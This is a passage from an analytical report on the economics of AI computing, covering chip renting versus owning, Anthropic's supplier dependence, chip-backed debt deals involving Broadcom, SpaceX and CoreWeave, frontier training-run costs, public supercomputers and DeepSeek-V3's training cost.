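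OpenAI is also far from owning Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project best known as OpenAI's. It expects to share the cost with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. Epoch AI counts Oracle's Stargate capacity as computing power that OpenAI rents.

### What an owner gains and what it risks

A company that owns its chips avoids paying a cloud provider's margin. Anthropic is thought to rent 600,000 TPUs from Google, and renting each one costs an estimated 39 cents an hour more than owning it, which adds up to about $2 billion a year.

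Assured supply can be worth more. When demand for Claude exceeded its contracted capacity in 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing power at much higher prices than in long contracts, according to its filing. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. If Anthropic incurred the whole $5 billion expense in the third quarter, it would have broken even had it paid 11% less for that computing power.

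An owner also controls when its chips are used. It can interrupt paid work to start a training run, keep old chips for experiments, or rent them out, as SpaceXAI has done.

In return, it has to find the capital and accept the risk that the chips sit idle or become outdated. On the earlier estimates, 100,000 GB200s cost about $4.5 billion to install and then $1.5 billion a year in capital charges, building and staff, even if they are never used. A developer may still have to pay these costs if its next model disappoints customers.

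Renting avoids these risks only if the contract is short. The table sets out who usually bears them.

| | Owner that uses its own chips | Lessee | Renter with a long contract | Short-term renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full price up front | yes | no | no | no |
| Pays for idle chips | yes | yes | yes, up to the minimum | no |
| Is stuck with outdated chips | until it sells them | until the lease ends | often until the contract ends | no |
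| Keeps what the chips are worth afterwards | yes | no | no | no |
| Risks losing access in a shortage | hardly | hardly | mainly at renewal | yes |

Anthropic's contracts are mostly in the middle two columns. If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised, it has to pay the difference, and the Amazon contract has similar terms. It therefore bears much of an owner's risk of idle chips without being able to sell them. But it avoids most of the initial cost and the risk that five-year-old TPUs will be worth very little.

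### Do renters depend on their rivals?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing power but also develop competing models. Anthropic's prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" or learn about the company's plans from its orders. They are also Anthropic's investors, distributors and customers. These three companies and SpaceXAI, which also develops its own models, account for about 62% of the $644 billion in named contracts.

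However, no single supplier accounts for more than about a quarter of that sum, and Anthropic can run its work on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, with AMD GPUs due to follow. It has spent years on software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. If Amazon tried to exploit its position at contract renewal, Anthropic could move the work elsewhere, as long as someone had spare chips. A small developer whose code runs on only one kind of chip would have far less choice.

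The suppliers would also lose a lot by cutting Anthropic off. Google would put at least $121.3 billion in revenue at risk, along with the value of its shares in Anthropic. Suppliers including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD bought another $26 billion of shares in November, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026). A long contract that Anthropic can't cancel is expensive if demand falls, but it probably protects Anthropic better than a short one if a supplier wants its chips back.

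The list of suppliers overstates Anthropic's independence because the chips it leases from Broadcom are Google's TPUs. About 44% of the named contracts therefore depend on Google's designs, and the share would exceed half with the additional TPUs planned for 2028 to 2031. Google couldn't easily disable chips already installed in someone else's building, but it could sell Anthropic fewer of the next generation. Google also has some financial influence because it can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

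Anthropic's dependence on SpaceXAI is more immediate. If SpaceXAI gave notice in the spring of 2027, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that costs it $3.1 billion a month. Nvidia expects chips to remain scarce until at least January 2028, and having several other suppliers would help little if their chips were already promised to other customers.

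## Why lenders treat some chips as better collateral

In three deals in 2026, banks and investment firms agreed to provide about $140 billion for AI chips and related equipment, with the hardware as collateral. If the company using the chips stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell or lease them to someone else. The amount they would get is the chips' residual value, which can differ a lot from the value in a company's accounts because it depends on finding another user. Almost any cloud company or developer can use an Nvidia GPU, but far fewer can use a TPU. A TPU should therefore be worse collateral, and a loan against it should cost more. Some lenders did charge more in late 2026, though the chip was probably not the main reason.

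### What the next user would pay

An installed rack seldom moves, as the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors notes in *The Second Contract* (2026). A lender that takes one over will usually have to lease it out where it stands, so its residual value depends on what the next user will pay for an hour of computing. The lender would rather accept a low rent than leave the rack switched off, and that user won't pay more than the same work costs elsewhere.

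That range is wide for a TPU v7. On the earlier figures, electricity costs about 9 cents per hour of use, while owning a new chip costs an outside buyer $1.24 per hour. If only one company could use the chip, the rent might fall close to 9 cents. Several bidders would push the rent up towards $1.24, or towards the price of the same work on a newer chip.

Because TPUs have few users, they may also stand idle for longer. A company new to TPUs may need months to adapt its software, and hardware that loses its value evenly over five years loses 10% of its purchase price in six months. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because they serve a narrower group of users. Anthropic is one of the largest TPU users, so if it defaulted, demand for TPUs would drop just as its chips came back on the market.

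GPUs are not safe collateral either. In 2025 xAI's lenders obtained the right to take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs in Memphis and rent it out if xAI defaulted on a $5 billion loan. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that the lenders would want to use that right. About 9% of such GPUs fail each year, and a cluster is worth much less without the engineers who know how to keep it running. CoreWeave's lenders also seem cautious. According to Cape Fear Advisors, their loan terms reduce the value of the GPUs evenly to zero over six years.

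### From residual value to the cost of computing

Leaving out the lender's profit, an interest rate is roughly:

interest rate ≈ safe rate + yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

Suppose the safe interest rate is 4.5% and the user of the chips has a 5% chance of defaulting each year. If the user defaults, lenders expect to lose 30% of the loan if many other companies could take over the chips, and 60% if few could. The table applies the resulting interest rates to hardware that costs $28,000 per chip, is bought entirely with borrowed money, and has the TPU v7's speed and running costs.

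| | Many possible users | Few possible users |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Capital charge per year | $6,650 | $6,920 |
| Cost per useful hour | $1.30 | $1.34 |

In this example, the less marketable chip costs 3% more per useful hour. If the borrower were safer, with a 1% annual chance of default, the gap in interest would shrink from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3. Residual value therefore matters most to developers that might fail, and hardly at all to a company like Microsoft.

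A lender that expects to recover less may also lend less. If it lends 90% of the price of a $10 billion chip order, the buyer has to raise $1 billion. If it lends 70%, the buyer has to raise $3 billion, which a young company might be unable to do.

### The $63 billion financing

The largest of the three deals is the October 2026 deal, in which a new company buys TPU systems from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027, and the new company will repay its lenders from five years of rent. Observer reports that two Anthropic subsidiaries signed the leases and that the parent company guaranteed the rent.

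The debt is partly senior and partly junior. If the rent stops, senior lenders get their money back first. Junior lenders get what is left, so they charge more interest. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. The junior debt is roughly $18 billion, and Blackstone's funds took half of it at a yield above 10%.

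Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic defaults and the racks are sold:

Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of the amount still owed on the lease − sale price of the racks

If Anthropic owes 100 and the racks fetch 60, Broadcom pays 12.5. If senior debt makes up 69 of the 100 and junior debt the other 31, the 72.5 from the sale and Broadcom repays the senior lenders in full and leaves the junior lenders at most 3.5. If the racks fetch 90 instead, Broadcom pays nothing and the junior lenders get 21. Instead of paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or, in some circumstances, return the racks to the company that first sold them, for a price agreed in advance.

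Broadcom estimates that it could owe as much as $43 billion once all the racks are in place. Under the formula, it would owe that much if Anthropic defaulted with about $59 billion still to pay and the racks were worthless. This maximum is almost equal to the senior debt, so the senior lenders depend mainly on Broadcom's ability to pay and have little reason to worry about the price of used TPUs. The junior lenders have no such promise from Broadcom, so their yield is better evidence of what lenders think of Anthropic and its chips.

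A similar deal in June shows roughly what Broadcom's support is worth. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for an earlier batch of Anthropic's TPUs, with Broadcom's liability limited to $29 billion. The largest senior part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the junior part, which Broadcom doesn't support, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point difference as an upper limit on the value of the guarantee, because the senior lenders also get paid first. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year.

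Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can be turned into shares. These notes would help Anthropic pay its rent and avoid a default, whereas the guarantee pays the lenders after one. The notes could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion TPU lease, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert at 85% of the market price, which would give Broadcom about $1.18 in shares for each dollar lent.

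### Borrowing against Nvidia chips

In November SpaceX arranged about $44 billion to lease Nvidia's Rubin systems, again through a separate company that will own them. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* reports that investors offered more than SpaceX first sought. The table's yields for this deal come from TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal*. Neither article mentions a guarantee from Nvidia.

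| Deal (2026) | Chips | Who pays the rent | Broadcom's maximum liability | Largest senior part | Junior part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | TPUs | Anthropic | $29 billion | 5.75% | 8.5% |
| October | TPUs | Anthropic | about $43 billion | not disclosed | above 10% |
| November | Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX | none | 8.26% | 8.36% |

Cloud companies that specialise in AI also borrow against Nvidia chips. CoreWeave was working on a $4.3 billion loan backed by chips and a contract with Meta, and demand was well above that amount, according to UA.News' *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV*. But on 1 December, CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 yielded 16.57%. These bonds are unsecured, so their holders have no direct claim on particular chips or contracts. CoreWeave can borrow cheaply enough to buy more chips only if it gives lenders first claim on them and on the rental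 income from them.

Nvidia has supported some of its customers' financing too. In October 2025, Quartz's *Elon Musk's xAI to raise $20 billion using special Nvidia-backed structure* reported that Nvidia would invest about $2 billion in a company that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. That money was equity, so Nvidia would lose it before the lenders lost anything. Broadcom's June deal seems to have pressured Nvidia to do more. Mint reports that, according to people close to the situation, Jensen Huang was "irate" about the deal and summoned Wall Street executives to California to arrange a bigger programme.

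### How much is due to the chip?

The October and November deals seem to support the view that lenders prefer Nvidia chips, though the deals differ in several ways besides the type of chip. Junior lenders wanted more than 10% from a company leasing TPUs to Anthropic, and 8.36% from one leasing GPUs to SpaceX a few weeks later. Broadcom also had to support the TPUs' resale value, while SpaceX apparently needed no such help from Nvidia.

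Lenders also consider the tenant's credit. SpaceX earns money outside AI, while Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter. The yields on SpaceX's debt also suggest that lenders were thinking mainly about SpaceX's credit. Its junior lenders would be among the first to lose money if the GPUs fetched too little to repay the debt, yet they get only 0.1 percentage points more than the senior lenders, presumably because they think a default is unlikely.

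CoreWeave's loan documents give more direct evidence, because the chips are Nvidia's in every case. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company can borrow up to 90 cents on the dollar if its customer has an investment-grade credit rating, and up to 75 cents if not. The newsletter puts the frontier laboratories in the second group. xAI's history suggests the same thing. It reportedly needed Nvidia's money to finance Nvidia chips when it was an independent start-up, but SpaceX, which now owns it, seems to have financed chips without Nvidia's help.

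Anthropic's junior debt in October was seven times the size of SpaceX's, which was about $2.6 billion. Few investors can take billions of dollars of risk on one company, so a deal that large may have to offer a higher rate to attract the last investors it needs. Banks were also still finding part of Anthropic's June debt hard to sell when the October deal came, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

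Between June and October, the yield on junior debt for Anthropic's TPUs rose by at least 1.5 percentage points. The chip type, tenant and supplier were the same, so something else must have caused the rise, perhaps the larger amount of debt, Anthropic's disclosures about its losses in the meantime, or market conditions. Interest rates were rising, and some banks considered pulling out. Citing The Wall Street Journal, wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic* reports that they stayed after Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, accepted higher rates and extended the company's guarantees. The market was still open to some borrowers, since SpaceX borrowed easily less than a month later.

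A clean test would compare two loans to the same developer in the same month, one against GPUs and one against TPUs, with no guarantee on either. Without that comparison, we can say only that the chip probably accounts for part of the difference and the tenant's credit for more. KBRA similarly says, in a summary of its research on this kind of lending, that similar hardware can carry different risks depending on whether repayment relies on a project's income, on the lease and the residual value, or on a tenant or guarantor.

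Even if the chip accounted for all 1.6 points, it would have little effect on the cost of computing. Junior debt is less than a third of the October financing, so the average interest rate would rise by about half a point. That would add a little over 1 cent to a useful hour on a TPU v7, which costs 68 cents less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200 in the earlier comparison. For Anthropic, the more important question was whether it could borrow that much at all.

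### Are used chips undervalued?

Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, thinks lenders give too little weight to the chance of finding a second customer for a rack of chips. He expects lenders to learn "that the compute itself has value", and compares the chips to Spirit Airlines' planes. Spirit cancelled all its flights in May 2026, and by November another carrier had received the first of three former Spirit planes.

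Gray has an interest in this argument because Blackstone manages money for insurers that could buy such debt. But Blackstone has also put $9 billion of clients' money into the part of the October deal that Broadcom doesn't protect. The shortage of chips supports his view for now. If Anthropic defaulted in 2027 for reasons of its own, other developers would probably want its capacity quickly. The airline comparison is weaker over the life of the loan, since a plane can fly for decades and move to wherever there is demand. Chips may be worth little after five years, and a developer is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen and used chips are cheap. In such a slump, even Nvidia's large market might not help much, because failing cloud companies would be trying to lease out the same GPUs.

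As more companies learn to use TPUs, the chips should become easier to lease again after a default. Meta already runs them, Oracle plans to offer them to its cloud customers, and OpenAI reportedly wants to buy some. Google might also take returned chips, since it already runs millions. As the only bidder, it could insist on a very low price, so even two or three other serious bidders would help lenders considerably. If those bidders cut the idle time after a default by six months, lenders would save about 10% of the hardware's original price. For a loan covering the full price, with a 5% yearly chance of default, that would justify an interest rate about half a percentage point lower. Selling more TPUs to financially weak companies would help less, because those companies might fail at the same time as Anthropic.

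Wider sales could therefore remove much of the gap due to the chip, but Anthropic would still pay more than SpaceX as long as lenders thought it more likely to default.

### What supplier finance does for a new developer

When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Besides the June loan for TPUs, this included $15.2 billion for five data centres. Google had promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, the company that leases the buildings for Anthropic's use, stopped paying. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. That conclusion looks a little optimistic given the banks' hesitation in October, although the deal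 went through.

Supplier finance can thus give a developer chips it couldn't buy with its own money, but the supplier decides whom to help. Apollo (2026), which led the June deal, announced it as the start of a programme with Broadcom and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. At the June price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $700 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are named as customers. A small laboratory that will never order a gigawatt of chips has little to offer Broadcom in return for a guarantee. Supplier finance therefore helps promising developers catch up with the hyperscalers but probably does little for anyone else.

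This financing also ties the developer to the supplier. Anthropic must pay five years' rent on the TPUs even if a better chip appears in the second year, and it can't use Broadcom's notes to lease Nvidia's. The prospectus warns that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. The terms also get worse if Anthropic runs into trouble. Missing revenue conditions makes the notes more expensive, and some kinds of default could make much of the rent due at once, when Anthropic could make only limited use of the notes. Anthropic says money from its share sale could give it more freedom in choosing equipment. The sale raised about $81 billion, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Boom Can Raise Billions*, so Anthropic may never need the notes.

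The limits on Broadcom's two guarantees and the notes add up to $114 billion, about as much as the $115 billion it expects to earn from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. The three are unlikely to reach their limits at the same time, but all of them depend on Anthropic, which is also on course to be Broadcom's largest customer for these chips that year. This exposure is hard to reconcile with the venture investor Veni Dhir's description of infrastructure suppliers as "the biggest guaranteed winners" in Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

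## What a frontier training run costs and who can pay for it

The final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 used up about $40 million of hardware value and electricity, on hardware that had cost about $800 million. Both estimates come from Cottier and colleagues, and either can pass for "the cost of GPT-4". To work out who can afford a frontier model, we have to keep three costs apart:

- The amortised cost is the part of the hardware's value that one run uses up, plus the electricity.
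- The acquisition cost is the money someone has to put up for the cluster before the run can start.
- The programme cost covers all the research behind the model, including experiments, failed runs and staff.

A company that keeps its chips in use with other work can judge a training run by its amortised cost. A newcomer must first pay the acquisition cost or persuade a lender to cover it, then fund a research programme before it has much to sell.

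Cottier and colleagues' formula shows why the first two costs can differ twentyfold:

amortised hardware cost ≈ hardware value at the start of the run × length of the run in years × 0.32

The factor of 0.32 matches the paper's assumption that hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year. If a chip has been on the market for a year when training starts, it has lost 28% of its original price. A three-month run then uses up 8% of the remaining value, or about 6% of the original price. The owner keeps the chip and can train the next model on it.

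### Costs up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues covered 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of training these models rose by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from cloud rental prices rose at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose cost the researchers had to guess, costs roughly tripled each year.

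They broke the costs down in two ways:

| | Final run, hardware and electricity only | Whole development, including staff |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 41 | 4 |
| Hardware | 90% (chips 44%, rest of the servers 29%, network 17%) | 47–64% |
| Electricity | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff, including shares | not counted | 29–49% |

Electricity's share is lower in the last column because the total there includes staff costs. Suppose hardware and electricity for a final run cost $100 million, of which electricity is $9 million. Experiments raise both costs by about the same proportion, so electricity stays at 9% of their sum. If staff then make up 40% of the full cost, electricity's share falls to 9% of the remaining 60%, or 5.4%.

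The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. The staff share is still the weakest part of the study because the researchers had to guess how much time contributors spent on each model, and they caution against applying it to later models.

### Did the billion-dollar run arrive?

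Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected this sooner, saying in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

For a while, training costs exceeded the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, cost $490 million, while the trend implied about $310 million for that date. But the record seems not to have risen since. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. With weeks left in the forecast period, no public estimate has reached $1 billion.

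No developer has published the cost of its largest 2026 models, so the forecast may still have come true. But there is good reason to think developers chose to spend their money on other things. GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Transformer, the growth in training runs paused because companies ran out of GPUs and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

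Estimates of the long-run growth rate of training costs have risen. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported that they were doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year. That rate describes a trend over several years and fits the last year and a half badly. A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is only a doubling each year.

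### The bill for the reference run

The reference run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours, which cost $700 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million, using a similar price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Its total is lower only because it assumes 246 million hours. Epoch AI's second estimate, based on hardware depreciation and electricity, also came to $490 million. In the data up to 2023, renting had cost about twice as much as owning, so H100 rents had probably fallen much closer to the owner's cost by 2025.

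Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% that year, which would put the reference run at around $900 million on rented H100s. At the $5.70 an hour that Anthropic may be paying for Colossus 1, the run would cost $2 billion.

Newer chips reduce the cost considerably. The table uses the hourly costs from the chip comparison above, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. It also gives the number of chips needed to finish in 146 days, which is how long 100,000 H100s would take, and the price of buying those chips with servers and network.

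| Chip | Chip-hours | Cost per hour | Cost of the run | Chips for 146 days | Acquisition cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, rented | 351 million | $2.00 | $700 million | 100,000 | – |
| Nvidia GB200, rented | 139 million | $3.70 | $510 million | 40,000 | – |
| Nvidia GB200, owned | 139 million | $2.03 | $280 million | 40,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Nvidia Rubin, owned | 87 million | $3.91 | $340 million | 25,000 | $2.5–3.3 billion |
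| Google TPU v7, rented by Anthropic | 150 million | $1.60 | $240 million | 43,000 | – |
| Google TPU v7, owned | 150 million | $1.24 | $190 million | 43,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Amazon Trainium3, owned | 542 million | $0.79 | $430 million | 155,000 | $2.3 billion |

Training at 8 bits would cut the owner's cost to about $140 million on the GB200, $110 million on Trainium3, $95 million on the TPU and $80 million on Rubin, though Rubin probably couldn't sustain 40% utilisation at that speed. So a developer with good terms and a skilled team could now repeat the largest known run of 2025 for $100 million to $500 million.

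The acquisition costs do not include the data centre building. The 40,000 GB200s would need about 116 megawatts, and a site costing $10 million per megawatt would bring the total to almost $3 billion. That total is probably too low, because according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens, or $4.4 billion for 116 megawatts at the same rate.

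A developer that spread the run over nine months would need only about 21,000 GB200s, at a little under $1 billion for the hardware. The amortised cost would stay about the same, since the number of chip-hours doesn't change, but the developer would have half as many chips for its other work.

The programme cost is the largest of the three. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

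| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu's estimates of each company's share are rough because they had to assume how well the company used its chips and what it paid per hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

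If the reference run were a developer's only release in a year and took up 10% of its research computing, the programme would cost $7 billion before salaries. At MiniMax's share, it would cost $3.1 billion. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development takes only 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. The difference is partly because OpenAI's $5 billion includes basic research and models it never released, which a company also has to pay for if it wants to stay at the frontier.

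### How long a cheaper chip helps an entrant

Moving from owned GB200s to owned TPUs saves about $95 million on the reference run and cuts computing costs in general by a third. On a $7 billion programme, that would save more than $2 billion. This would open frontier training only to companies that can spend $5 billion but not $7 billion, and there are probably few of them. The cheapest TPUs also go to customers that order them by the hundred thousand.

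Rising costs make the help temporary. Suppose a company can spend $700 million on its largest run, just enough to match the frontier, and its budget stays the same. A new chip then halves the cost of computing. For the same $700 million, the company can now do a run that would have cost $1.4 billion on the old chip. If frontier costs grow by a factor g each year, they reach $1.4 billion after:

delay = ln 2 ÷ ln g

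With g = 2.4, training costs double in nine and a half months. At Epoch AI's latest rate of 3.5, they double in six and a half. The July record suggests slower growth since GPT-4, with costs doubling every twelve months. The TPU's saving of a third would offset about four months of cost growth at the highest of these rates and seven at the lowest.

The calculation assumes that the company's rivals don't get the chip. If they do, they can use it for larger runs, and the entrant gains nothing. This is roughly what has happened with past improvements. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that training compute grows fivefold. Since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, developers seem to have used all of the improvement for larger runs and increased their spending as well.

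It also assumes a fixed budget, which doesn't fit a company that is growing quickly. If the budget grows by a factor b each year, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln(g ÷ b). With costs growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, the cheaper chip delays the point at which a company is priced out by 15 months if its budget doubles annually, and by four and a half years if its budget triples. If the budget grows faster than costs, the company will never be priced out, and the chip only helps it catch up sooner. Growth in funding therefore matters more to an entrant than the type of chip.

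Cost also affects competition among companies that already train frontier models, where a lasting cost advantage doesn't wear off in the same way. If two developers each spend $40 billion a year on computing and one pays half as much for each operation, it gets twice the computing power every year. Training compute at the frontier doubles about every five months, so the developer with lower costs can do a run of a given size about five months earlier. It can also charge users less, or keep the difference and spend it on more chips.

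The objection is right, and it explains why Google and Amazon design chips although neither needed them to enter the market. But the actual advantages are less than twofold. A TPU v7 costs Google about $1.03 an hour and Anthropic $1.60, so Google gets 1.55 times as much computing per dollar. That equals a little over three months of growth in training compute. Better research can easily outweigh it. Anthropic ended 2025 with about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power, yet by August 2026 it had nearly closed the gap in revenue, according to Epoch AI (2026).

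### Who has the money

The budgets below show the differences in scale, but they aren't strictly comparable because some are for building data centres and others for renting computing power.

| Buyer | Budget for AI computing | As a multiple of $700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers together, 2026 | nearly $700 billion | 1,000 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion | 71 |
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | 57 |
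| Alibaba, yearly average of its three-year plan from 2025 | about $18 billion | 25 |
| Z.ai, research only | $216 million | 0.3 |
| MiniMax, research only | $141 million | 0.2 |

The hyperscalers' figure comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), which notes that some of the money goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance. Even these companies are close to their limits. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference, but they can't keep increasing their spending much faster than their income for many years.

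OpenAI and Anthropic depend on revenue and investors' confidence. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies and lenders pay the upfront cost of the two companies' clusters. The reference run costs such a company less than 2% of its annual computing budget.

Only some Chinese developers could pay for the reference run. Alibaba could, since it said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, although it might not be able to get the chips. Start-ups such as Z.ai and MiniMax spent less on research computing in a whole year than the run would cost. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This limits how quickly the smaller firms can catch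 up without outside money.

### Public computing

Governments could afford the reference run too. Many pay for telescopes and particle accelerators that cost more than $700 million. But most of their public computing programmes are far too small for the run.

The United States' National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give academics computing power they couldn't otherwise get. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion for it over six years, or about $430 million a year. A pilot began in 2024 with machines contributed by government agencies, universities and companies. Two of the better machines for AI, DeltaAI in Illinois and Vista in Texas, have about 600 Nvidia GH200 chips each. The GPU in a GH200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a reasonable guess for the whole pilot is a few thousand H100-equivalents. Horizon, a supercomputer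 that the National Science Foundation planned for Texas with about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, would add about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, fully open since July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 GH200s. The British government wants to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, to about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

The European Union's plans are larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and later said there would be up to five. If the chips were GB200s, each gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Split among five sites, the fund would provide €4 billion each, which could just about pay for the chips but not the buildings. The Commission expects private investors to provide much of the money.

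| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for the reference run | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 H100s, Princeton's AI cluster in 2024 | 300 | 134 years | 27 years |
| NAIRR pilot | perhaps 4,000 | 10 years | 2 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 7 years | 18 months |
| JUPITER, a German supercomputer with EU funding | 24,000 | 20 months | 4 months |
| One EU gigafactory, planned | 250,000 | 2 months | 12 days |

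These times assume that one project gets the entire machine. Public computers normally serve hundreds of projects, but a government that cared enough could give one project the whole machine. JUPITER could do a 10^26 FLOP run in four months, and many of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that, if its chief architect is right. A gigafactory could do the reference run in two months. Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that the US Department of Energy announced with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025, would be about as fast.

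Public programmes lack the research that comes before the final run. A state that lent a laboratory its gigafactory for two months would cover the final run, which is perhaps a tenth of the laboratory's whole programme. OpenAI had about seven gigafactories' worth of computing power at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of it for research and training year-round.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

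In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published V3, a model that performed about as well as the best openly available American ones. Its technical report gave the training cost as $5.576 million, which may make most of the figures above seem irrelevant.

DeepSeek's number is a narrow, amortised cost. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

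It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which at $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million before servers and network. The company had many more chips than that. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, far more than DeepSeek has confirmed. Some of V3's tuning data came from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose development the $5.6 million also excludes. If final runs take up 10% to 23% of research computing, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the research computing behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $60 million.

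The number could still be correct, and it can be checked. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of 6 × weights × tokens gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is 343 teraFLOP per second per chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. This rate is believable, and an American laboratory would expect at least that much. DeepSeek paid about $1.70 per 10^18 FLOP, slightly more than the $1.40 of the reference run on rented H100s.

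The saving came from needing fewer operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took almost 12 times as much compute, and V3 beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Much of the difference in compute comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team with about 2,000 chips could get close to the frontier of a few months earlier. On Isambard-AI, a run of that size would take three weeks.

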